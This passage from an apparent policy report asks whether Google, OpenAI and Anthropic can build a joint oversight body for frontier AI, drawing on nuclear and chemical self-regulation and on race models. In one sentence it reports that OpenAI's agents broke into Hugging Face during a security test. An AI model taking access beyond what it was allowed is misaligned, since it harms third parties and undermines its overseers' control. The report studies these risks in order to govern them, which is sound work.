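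A government can also be a poor backstop. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements still missing across at least 62 nuclear plants, including some that the NRC had regarded as resolved since 1978. One of these problems could have melted a reactor core, and it had come up four times in the eleven years since the NRC declared it settled. INPO had been inspecting the same plants for about seventeen years by then. Either its inspectors had not pressed for these improvements, or pressure from other chief executives had not been enough to secure them.

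Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already concluded from Responsible Care's weaknesses that self-regulation should be only one part of how a country controls chemical pollution. An industry body may know more than the regulator about what its members are doing, but it tends to police them only as strictly as the regulator expects. In 1947, the SEC was satisfied with the NASD examining a third of its members' main offices each year. The NASD did not hire full-time examiners for all its districts until 1962, when the SEC began to supervise it more strictly.

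## How far have AI developers got in building a joint oversight body?

By early December 2026, no joint body could inspect or penalise the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had held talks about creating one, and journalists had reported the proposed body's provisional name and some of its planned work. These companies and others had accepted several sets of commitments that mostly leave each company to supervise itself.

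### The Frontier Model Forum

The developers already had a shared organisation, the Frontier Model Forum. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members fund it, and it publishes guidance and supports safety research. It cannot send inspectors into a laboratory, delay a release or fine a member that ignores its guidance. It resembles the West Basin Water Association, which had no power over its members' pumping.

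### From a proposal to talks

In the summer of 2026, developers were still asking the American government to take the lead. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI wanted to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests advanced models.

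Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made a different proposal on 14 July. According to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, he wanted an American-led body modelled on FINRA instead of a new federal agency. The body would test the most powerful systems before the public could use them. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* quotes him as saying that industry would probably have to provide most of the money, because the work requires highly skilled staff and a lot of computing power.

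Two days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Hassabis broadly agreed with the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. All three wanted outsiders to examine models before release. They also wanted a body that could set standards, certify that companies met them, and restrict access to systems that were too dangerous. This agreement did not commit any of them to submit to such a body.

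The question became more urgent that same month. During a security test, a group of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave this incident as one of two reasons for improving AI models more slowly. The other was AI's growing role in building its own successors. His essay, published on 12 September, proposed three steps:

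1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances without checks.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, but it couldn't take the second alone. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's chronology, reports that he asked for a narrow exemption from competition law.

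Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, who heads the developer xAI, endorsed Amodei's call. Musk suggested that competitors test one another's models before release, which might not require a new institution. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that developers already had strong reasons to move at a safe pace.

Talks about a joint body had begun before the essay appeared, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported on 15 September that OpenAI had confirmed that day it was working with the other two companies on Hassabis's idea. This confirmation is the strongest evidence that the project exists because it comes from one of the companies, but it doesn't show that they had agreed on what the body would do.

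### What journalists have reported about SAFA

On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Most of what the public knows about SAFA comes from this report, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, repeated the report but noted that her outlet had not verified it.

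A detailed summary by the journalist 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists four planned functions. SAFA would:

- support testing by outside organisations before developers release a model;
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- specify how developers should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made;
- set the qualifications for independent auditors.

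The third function could matter more than it seems, because a developer that has promised to test its models for dangerous abilities can currently decide for itself which tests are enough. A common standard would let outsiders judge whether the developer had kept its promise and compare it with its competitors.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. CAISI already does some of this testing, but some members thought it might lack the resources to keep up, and wanted to add more tests. The group had not settled how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work. Running large tests would make SAFA much more expensive, since it takes far more computing power than only approving auditors.

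Membership was also unsettled. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. 李 reports that the planners did not expect the first round to cover Meta or many developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. SAFA's standards might apply to these developers later if their models became capable enough, but it is unclear how SAFA could apply them to a company that declined to join. Unlike FINRA membership, SAFA membership would not be required by law.

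As Stan points out, no one had explained how SAFA would enforce its standards against its own members, either. It might publish a developer's failings, expel the developer, or rely on customers and insurers to require its certificates. These options differ as much as INPO's grading of nuclear plants differed from the early Responsible Care code, and it isn't clear from the comparison with FINRA which one the companies have in mind.

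The search for leaders had gone further. The working group was discussing several well-known people, including:

- Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026;
- Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden;
- Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state;
- Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, as a possible scientific adviser;
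- Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI, also as a possible scientific adviser.

金融界 reported that the companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive. The group had not yet contacted some of the other candidates, and some may no longer have been under consideration.

### Why the companies went ahead without the government

The three companies first wanted a body that the government would help run. According to 李, the White House considered the idea and drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after public opposition from Zuckerberg and from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips power most AI systems. Stan attributes the failure to a lack of support within the Trump administration. Both accounts could be true, since opposition from two such prominent companies may have weakened officials' support for the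 order.

The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government did anything more. The securities dealers already had a law supporting them when they founded their association, the NASD, but the AI developers would have to found theirs first and hope that a government backstop followed.

One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another body would solve the problem, and thought companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations to respond to public concern about risks. Whether that criticism applies to SAFA depends on whether it could do anything to its members that the Forum can't.

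One news aggregator has claimed that SAFA has formally launched, but no announcement by Google, OpenAI or Anthropic confirms this. On 30 November, OpenAI was still proposing what it called a starting point for shared standards, which would be odd if a joint body had already begun to set them. SAFA is best seen as a plan that the companies may still carry out on the timetable reported in September.

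### Duties inside each company

On 29 September, five days after the SAFA report, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). They were Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Musk's company, Meta and Nvidia. The chief executives of Meta and Nvidia had opposed the earlier plan.

Officials met the companies again on 3 December to set deadlines. CNA lists the following milestones from the White House's statement:

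| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team and hired an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a process for controls that keep its models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for these controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent committee of its board to review compliance with the Accord (an aim) |

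These duties fall on each company separately. A company hires its own auditor, writes its own controls and reviews its compliance through a committee of its own board. Two companies could meet every deadline with very different standards. The Accord involves more developers than SAFA was likely to include at first, but it doesn't create a body in which they oversee one another.

The two arrangements could fit together, since SAFA would set qualifications for the auditors the Accord asks companies to hire. But the companies must hire them by the end of December, and SAFA might not exist until 2027. In that case, each company will have to choose an auditor before the industry has agreed on who is qualified.

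It is also unclear how firm the deadlines are. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes them as binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. The White House used softer wording in places, stating that the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the end of January. None of the deadlines had passed by early December, so there was no record of compliance to judge yet.

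### Pledges in Paris and London

Two other agreements brought in more participants. In November, ten companies and the governments of Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands backed the Paris call for AI safety and security. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. They also agreed to develop and follow common technical standards.

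OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris call, as did Mistral, a French developer, and Cohere, a Canadian one. Cohere signed even though its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, had accused the leading American developers in September of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He did not object to rules themselves, only to who would write them. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the call. Google's absence matters for SAFA because the three companies planning that joint body had not all accepted the same public commitment to independent testing.

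The Dumfries House Principles, ten guidelines for developing AI, followed on 4 December. King Charles III had invited AI executives to Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, helped turn the discussions into a text. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) lists Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that helped develop the text. Under the principles, AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly.

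Some of the principles are more specific. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports the principle that humans should keep making decisions to kill or convict people, or to deny them care or liberty. The text also calls for international agreement on limits for biological weapons, AI that copies itself without permission, and attacks on critical systems. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes another principle, that developers and the organisations using their systems should share "proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", but nobody has the task of deciding what share is proportionate.

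Accounts differ on whether the companies signed the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls the companies signatories. Freedom Bunker, a less established outlet, reports that they agreed to the principles but did not formally sign them. Whether they signed makes little practical difference, because the principles include no enforcement or reporting requirement. The Ditchley Foundation said it did not intend the principles to prescribe a system of regulation.

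Hassabis attended the launch at Buckingham Palace as Google DeepMind's chairman. The National reports that he gave up running Google's AI work in August and planned to spend more time on policy. He may therefore have more time to promote the joint body he proposed, but less authority to commit Google to its rules.

Governments are also making plans. Britain wants world leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in November 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles to head off*. Australia announced in November that it would create a regulator for frontier developers and give it the power to impose penalties, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

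### What Anthropic and OpenAI wrote on 30 November

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each published an essay on 30 November arguing that developers need common rules, but they emphasised different ways of getting them.

Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and regulators could block those that posed an unacceptable risk, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa*. Amodei argued that self-regulation was not enough, because a single developer that ignored the rules could endanger the public. In Amodei's argument, an outsider could undo what the members provide, which is a more severe problem than in the founding game, where an outsider merely enjoys it.

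He also reported that Anthropic had begun, on its own, to work with embedded evaluators, the first of his three steps from September. This goes further than the auditor the Accord requires, at least on paper, because the evaluators are meant to have access like an employee's and to examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished product.

La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo de la* describes two further measures. Anthropic postponed the main stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Its staff must also wait 14 days after training a new model before using it to research the next one's capabilities. Amodei wanted the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models, more than four times as long as Anthropic's own. He presented Anthropic's measures as experiments,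 not permanent commitments.

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, hopes to create a "race to the top" in which competitors copy Anthropic's safety practices, and concedes that this works best if Anthropic is in the lead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi doubted that Anthropic's example would be enough, arguing that staying in the lead also pushes competitors to build more powerful systems faster, which is not worth it if the practices they copy are inadequate.

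*People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman and OpenAI, proposed two principles for shared standards. The first would limit how capable AI may become relative to people, and the limit could rise as safety methods improve. The second would require developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds.

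OpenAI favoured using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to define the thresholds. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that the company promised to publish its own progress on this measure, although the figures are commercially sensitive. A shared measure would make it easier to check whether a developer had reached a threshold, but judging its safeguards would be harder. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI acknowledging that interpreting the standards would require some judgement. If each developer made that judgement about itself, developers would not be held to a common standard.

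OpenAI also said that acting alone had put it at a real competitive disadvantage when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. It often makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. A joint body could supply that information even before it had any power to penalise its members. But by early December, the only outsiders any company had publicly described as already at work in these arrangements were the evaluators at Anthropic, and they oversee just one developer.

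| Arrangement | Members | Who pays | What it can inspect | What it can impose | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta | Members | Nothing without a member's consent | No penalties for ignoring its guidance | Operating since 2023 |
| SAFA | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning it; membership rules unsettled | Probably industry; terms unknown | Undecided; may test models itself or leave this to others | Undecided | Talks confirmed by OpenAI; other details come from unnamed sources |
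| White House Accord | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, Musk's company | Each company hires its own auditor | Each auditor monitors the company that hired it | No known penalties | Signed; first deadlines on 31 December |
| Paris call | Ten companies and six governments, without Google or Meta | Unknown | Some independent testing, on terms not yet clear | No known penalties | Signed; open to others |
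| Dumfries House Principles | No formal membership; several developers helped draft them | No standing body to fund | Nothing | Nothing | Published |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Anthropic only | Unknown | Safety practices, models and training processes | No known penalties; evaluators can report incidents | Work begun, according to Anthropic |

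## Do the lessons of the commons hold for AI developers?

Some of the lessons hold. Frontier developers are few, they already talk to one another, and a disaster would hurt them all. Similar conditions helped water users in California and the owners of nuclear plants. But a developer might gain a lasting lead by secretly breaking the rules once, before the others could respond, a danger that farmers sharing a canal rarely face. How well the lessons apply also depends on what the developers would be protecting together.

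### What do AI developers share?

A joint oversight body could protect three different things, and an outsider affects each of them differently.

| Shared benefit | What an outsider can do | Resulting problem |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding catastrophe | Add its own risk to everyone's | Each developer would rather the others took the costly precautions |
| Public trust | Enjoy the trust that members earn, or ruin it with an accident | Free-riding, unless the public can tell members from outsiders |
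| Time for safety work | Cut the time short by pushing ahead | Restraint is worth little unless every leading developer joins in |

Suppose three developers each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 6%. If two of them cut their risk to 0.5%, the total falls to about 3%, and the third developer accounts for about two-thirds of what remains. Precautions by some developers therefore help even if others take none, as contributions do in the founding game. They help less if the third developer takes advantage of its rivals' caution to move faster.

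The chemical companies' shared resource was public trust. Responsible Care protected outsiders' share prices as well as members', which weakened the incentive to join. An AI body could avoid this problem if customers or insurers required a certificate that only members could get.

Time is different because the amount the world has depends only on the most advanced developer. If two of three equally advanced companies stop for a year and the third carries on, the world gains little time and the two that stopped fall a year behind. Each company therefore has good reason to hold back only if the others do.

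*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classifies ways communities could govern the resources that go into AI: training data, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), benchmarks and pooled computing power. It draws on Ostrom's later work on polycentric governance, in which several overlapping authorities, rather than a single central one, manage a complex system.

Ostrom's approach suits computing power, which users compete for, better than it suits model weights. Copying weights doesn't use them up, so her rules for limiting how much each user takes have no obvious equivalent. The danger comes from what people do with the model. Overlapping authorities can make up for one another's mistakes, but a single developer outside their jurisdiction could still cause a catastrophe.

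*Beyond Training* (2026) makes a similar objection to voluntary governance in general. A self-regulatory body can bind its members, but not a company that stays out or someone who modifies an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Voluntary rules therefore create "a floor that binds only the signatories". This judgement assumes that no independent institution certifies the companies. SAFA might weaken the objection by setting qualifications for auditors, but it still couldn't bind people who never joined.

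### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival winning.

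If nobody knows how skilled any team is, a team that cuts its safety slightly improves its chance of winning but makes its own AI more dangerous. The two effects balance when

s = µ / (e × n),

where n is the number of teams. If this comes to more than 1, teams choose complete safety. The table shows the chance of disaster when µ is 1, which means that dropping all precautions can make up for the widest possible gap in skill.

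| Teams | Skills unknown, e = 1 | Skills unknown, e = 0.5 | Skills public, e = 1 | Skills public, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 67% | 42% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% | 75% | 53% |
| 6 | 83% | 67% | 86% | 72% |

More teams and more enmity between them both raise the risk. The risk also rises when teams know one another's skill, because the leading team then takes only as much care as it can without losing its lead, which is very little in a close race.

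This result is weaker evidence against an institution that shares information between developers than it seems. The teams in the model choose their safety level once and can't make an agreement, so information only helps them compete. Armstrong and colleagues suggested joint projects and agreements as ways to escape the race, but didn't model how teams would create or enforce them.

### The assurance problem

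Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, were more hopeful. They identified five factors that favour cooperation:

- high trust: each developer expects the others to cooperate;
- shared upside: all gain a lot if everyone cooperates;
- shared downside: all lose a lot if nobody does;
- low exposure: a developer loses little if it cooperates alone;
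- low advantage: a developer gains little by exploiting the others' restraint.

If the advantage is low enough, developers are in an assurance game like the herders'. A herder needed better than even odds that his neighbour would hold back, because he would lose a full unit if he held back alone. If he stood to lose only a quarter of a unit, he would have needed only better than a one-in-five chance. A minimum participation threshold could similarly reduce what developers lose by holding back alone.

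Askell and colleagues also thought some developers might misjudge their situation by ignoring safety risks or caring too much about relative gains. Correcting these mistakes could make cooperation easier. This argument is weaker where relative position does determine who gets the customers and investment.

Two of the people whose companies are planning SAFA have described their position as an assurance problem. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he replied, "I think so." Amodei said that he would prefer this as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These answers are weak evidence of willingness to hold back, because an executive who intended to keep racing while others paused would have reason to say the same. Anthropic's delay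 of its next model and OpenAI's pause in September are better evidence, because each company gave something up, but neither step committed the company to lasting restraint.

### What newer models add

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms developing a technology that could destroy them both, where each firm decides when to stop for good. A firm carries on whatever its rival does if the danger is small compared with the profit from further progress, but if the danger is large enough, it prefers to stop only if its rival stops too. When each can immediately see what the other has done, neither goes beyond a certain level of technology.

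If two rival firms take too long to find out what the other is doing, both may race until disaster strikes, although they would rather have stopped together. The same can happen if each suspects that the other would never stop. Small improvements in detection speed don't always help, because they also let each firm wait for its rival to stop first. An overseer that reports breaches a little sooner might therefore achieve nothing unless its reports are fast enough to make stopping safe.

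A second model, by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, lets firms pause while safety research catches up and then resume. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate, β. Safety research advances at a speed g, a fraction of the fastest speed at which AI can advance. The outcome depends on the rate at which racing exposes the firms to disaster:

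- below (1 − g)(α − β), firms can't sustain lasting restraint;
- between that level and (1 − g)α, they may either race or keep pace with safety research;
- above (1 − g)α, always racing no longer makes sense for both firms.

In one example, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. A disaster rate of 0.9 falls between them, so either outcome is possible. A leader that slows down temporarily against a rival that never does loses about 1.5% of its expected payoff. This small loss is enough to keep both firms racing if each expects the other to race.

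Developers can also train a model in secret before releasing it. When the danger is intermediate, they may then keep restraining themselves only if rivals would find out about a breach quickly. Information about rivals helps here, unlike in the 2013 race model, because firms can respond to a breach by ending their own restraint.

Both models assume that the firms agree on how dangerous the technology is. Suppose one developer thinks the danger is high and another thinks it is low. The first would stop if the second did, but the second would carry on regardless, so reassuring each about the other's intentions wouldn't help. Zuckerberg's response to Amodei's essay suggests that such disagreement is a real possibility.

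*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines how much difference a common speed limit would make. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Situation | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two developers race | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three developers race | 18 months | 75% |
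| Four or five developers race | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers, no commercial prize for speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Three developers under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

The table shows how incentives change the outcome if a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is right. The 18 months and the 75% come from that scenario, so the table doesn't show how dangerous a real race would be. A racing developer counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and it hopes to take the main commercial prize from its rivals. It would therefore accept another month's delay only if the delay reduced the danger about 33 times as much as a group choosing a common speed would require.

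Gan found that restraint by one developer achieves much less than a rule that binds them all. He also concluded that the White House Accord wouldn't slow the race, because it requires audits but doesn't limit each company's speed. In his model, making every developer spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. The benefit would be larger if the developers didn't respond by racing faster.

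A shared danger may not affect a company's decision to take the lead. In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), a disaster does the same damage to the leader and the follower, so a company choosing between the two positions weighs only the leader's larger share of the profits against the cost of taking the lead. The model also includes the cost of finding a partner, which makes cooperation unprofitable without a go-between. This obstacle matters less for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which already know one another.

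### How well do the conditions fit?

The clearest advantage is that there are few leading developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that this makes the field easier to oversee, and that other companies are likely to copy the leaders' practices. Small groups also did much better in the founding experiments. The leading developers meet often through the Frontier Model Forum and the talks about SAFA, so each has some chance to respond to what the others do.

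The number of developers involved is small only if those behind the frontier can be left out, and it is hard to say where the frontier ends. A canal serves a known set of fields, but an AI developer that trails today may lead next year, and users can modify an open-weight model without the developer's permission. A governing body can therefore choose its members without controlling who builds the next dangerous system.

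Open publication might also reduce the pressure to race. Gan shows that if every developer published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the speed they would have chosen together. He acknowledges that real releases come late and leave out a lot of private research. They also reach foreign rivals, which his model doesn't include.

Common suppliers could help keep developers inside an institution, as insurers did in nuclear power. Only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips (Scher, 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). Nvidia, which designs many of them, signed the Accord, but it sells more chips when developers compete. Outside evaluators such as METR have less to lose from restraint, but they depend on developers for access.

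Visible incidents can also bring a group together. The attack on Hugging Face drew attention to a danger all the developers faced, much as salty wells did for the water users in West Basin. Engineers could tell those water users how much they were overpumping, but nobody can yet tell AI developers how much restraint would be enough.

Knowing about a danger may not change behaviour much either. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reuses the game, a safe choice moved a company forward by 1 unit and an unsafe one by 1.5. The race lasted nine rounds on average. Each unsafe choice increased the chance that the company would lose everything at the end.

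Neither the level of risk nor players' attitudes to risk affected choices as the researchers had predicted. Players' choices depended more on how they had started, what their opponent did and whether they feared falling behind. This suggests that an institution should reassure developers about their rivals as well as warn them about the danger. But the risk in the game fell only on the company that took it, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to a disaster that would hurt everyone.

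The biggest difference from the commons is probably how much a developer could gain from a single breach. Hawthorne saved money by overpumping, but it couldn't take over its neighbours' businesses that way. In Gan's model, a developer with a year's lead over two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning the commercial prize, compared with 33% if all three are level. He set the value of a lead to produce the racing speed he had assumed, so these figures aren't independent evidence of what a lead is worth. Real leads may be worth less if customers switch easily to a newer AI model. Ostrom found that many lasting institutions impose a small penalty for a first offence, but this would come too late if the offence gave a developer a decisive lead.

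Investors add to the pressure. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone made agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these commitments run for years, and a company that slows down may find them harder to pay for.

Developers may also have little time to learn from mistakes. The water users of Raymond and West Basins took seven to nine years to get from a lawsuit to agreed cuts. In the scenario Gan uses, the dangerous period lasts 18 months, and half of the progress comes in the last three months. The ozone treaties show that founders can sometimes move faster and tighten their limits as evidence arrives, but an AI catastrophe might leave no chance to correct the rules.

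### Can developers check on one another?

Commitment depends on monitoring, and no one has yet shown that outsiders can reliably verify restraint in AI research, though there are many ideas for how to do it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying and enforcing international AI agreements, one of which lists up to a hundred policies. Scher catalogues 28 ways to check whether researchers are obeying limits, and says that some are not yet ready to use.

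A body whose members had agreed to inspections could start with the simpler ones. It could place full-time auditors inside each company, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at every American nuclear plant since 1978. It could also require several employees from different divisions to sign statements that their company was doing no forbidden work. AI systems could search a company's code for violations without showing trade secrets to human inspectors. The inspectors would still have to check that the system searched all the relevant code and that nobody had tricked it.

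Small experiments are easy to hide, unlike large data centres. Scher cites a finding that about half the innovations behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing power than eight advanced chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Researchers usually need bigger experiments to learn which ideas work at scale, so inspectors might still detect an attempt to use those ideas. Detection may become harder as AI takes over more of the research, because a company can copy an AI researcher much more easily than it can hire a human one.

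Technical checks have a similar gap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record what goes into and out of a computing cluster, even if the parties don't trust the same hardware. This could help show how a developer used the computers it declared, but not that it had declared them all.

Some rules for AI developers are easier to enforce than others. A governing body can easily see whether a company has released a model without the required tests, because the release is public. A limit on models that a company uses only internally would be much harder to enforce. The evaluators embedded at Anthropic may show how much insiders can find out, at least at a company that invited them in.

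Rival countries have verified sensitive agreements before. *Who Can Say No?* points out that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors visit missile sites. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. But a pause can become harder to verify the longer it lasts.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, explains why deterring cheating requires better monitoring the longer a research pause lasts. Countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a country that secretly resumes research needs less and less time to reach the frontier. In his example, a follower could do this in 12 months at the start but in under six months after two years, which leaves the other country less time to respond.

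Eventually, the cost of monitoring exceeds what one of the countries gains from cooperating. In the example, this happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to nearly 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These dates depend on invented national payoffs, but the underlying problem is serious for the AI Futures Project, which has proposed a five-year pause.

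### Who would join, and who could block it?

The following cases use the founding game to illustrate, not forecast, how membership might affect a joint body. They assume that the body limits how fast its members develop AI and enforces the limit perfectly, and that each company considers only its own interests.

If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are about equally advanced and well ahead of everyone else, a limit on development needs all three. Two of them would gain little time by slowing down while the third continued, so they would abandon the limit if the third refused. None of the three can free-ride, which makes founding the institution easier, but each can hold out for better terms. Meta and Musk's company would benefit from the limit without accepting it, and could use the time to catch up. The founders might tolerate this while their lead was large. As it shrank, they would have to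 bring the outsiders in or give up the limit.

Five AI developers and Nvidia, whose main business is chips, signed the Accord. If restraint by the three leading developers is enough to make the body worthwhile, it doesn't depend on Meta or Musk's company, and each would do better outside. They would need another reason to join, such as a certificate that customers demanded. If the body is worthwhile only with all five developers, none can free-ride, but any of them could block it. Zuckerberg's doubts would then matter as much as the founders' enthusiasm. Nvidia could penalize developers that stay out by refusing to sell them chips, but it would lose those sales and might drive customers to other suppliers.

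American restraint would help Chinese developers catch up, though perhaps less than it seems. In the scenario Gan uses, a follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. This source shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. American companies could therefore pause briefly on their own without losing their lead. A longer pause would require the leading Chinese developers to join, so they could demand concessions, as Russia did over the Kyoto Protocol.

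A Chinese company might also be unable to make a believable promise without its government's support, and so might an American company whose government wants it to stay ahead.

A body that only set standards for testing and incident reporting would be easier to start. Its members would give up much less, so an outsider would gain less by staying out, and the three founders could go ahead even if others refused. It would also do less to slow the race, because a developer could meet every standard and still move as fast as it liked.

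## Would a body founded by the leading developers restrain them or protect them?

The same rule can both restrain the leading developers and protect them. If SAFA made every developer pass an expensive audit, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to submit to it, but so would smaller competitors with less money to pay for it. Critics also worry that a joint body would let competitors agree to compete less, or would persuade governments that they don't need to legislate.

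### Keeping competitors out

Aidan Gomez of Cohere was objecting to who would write the rules when he accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that fixed compliance costs favour large companies. A $2 million audit takes 0.02% of a company's annual revenue if that revenue is $10 billion, but 20% if it is $10 million. The larger company might welcome an audit requirement if it expected smaller competitors to give up.

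The usual way to keep rules from protecting the leading developers is to exempt developers below a certain size. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July 2026. It would require audits and assessments that depend on a developer's revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that companies that only use AI tools built by others would have the lightest duties.

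But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A small team could modify an open-weight model to help with cyberattacks and earn nothing from it. A threshold based on capability, which SAFA's planners seem to prefer, would cover that team but might make it pay the full price of an audit. A body could use capability to decide which models need testing and revenue to decide who pays, as West Basin's water producers paid dues roughly in proportion to their pumping.

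A capability threshold also binds the most advanced developers first. While they wait for test results, less advanced developers can catch up. A body that tested only the most capable models would therefore protect its founders much less than one that required a certificate from every developer in the market.

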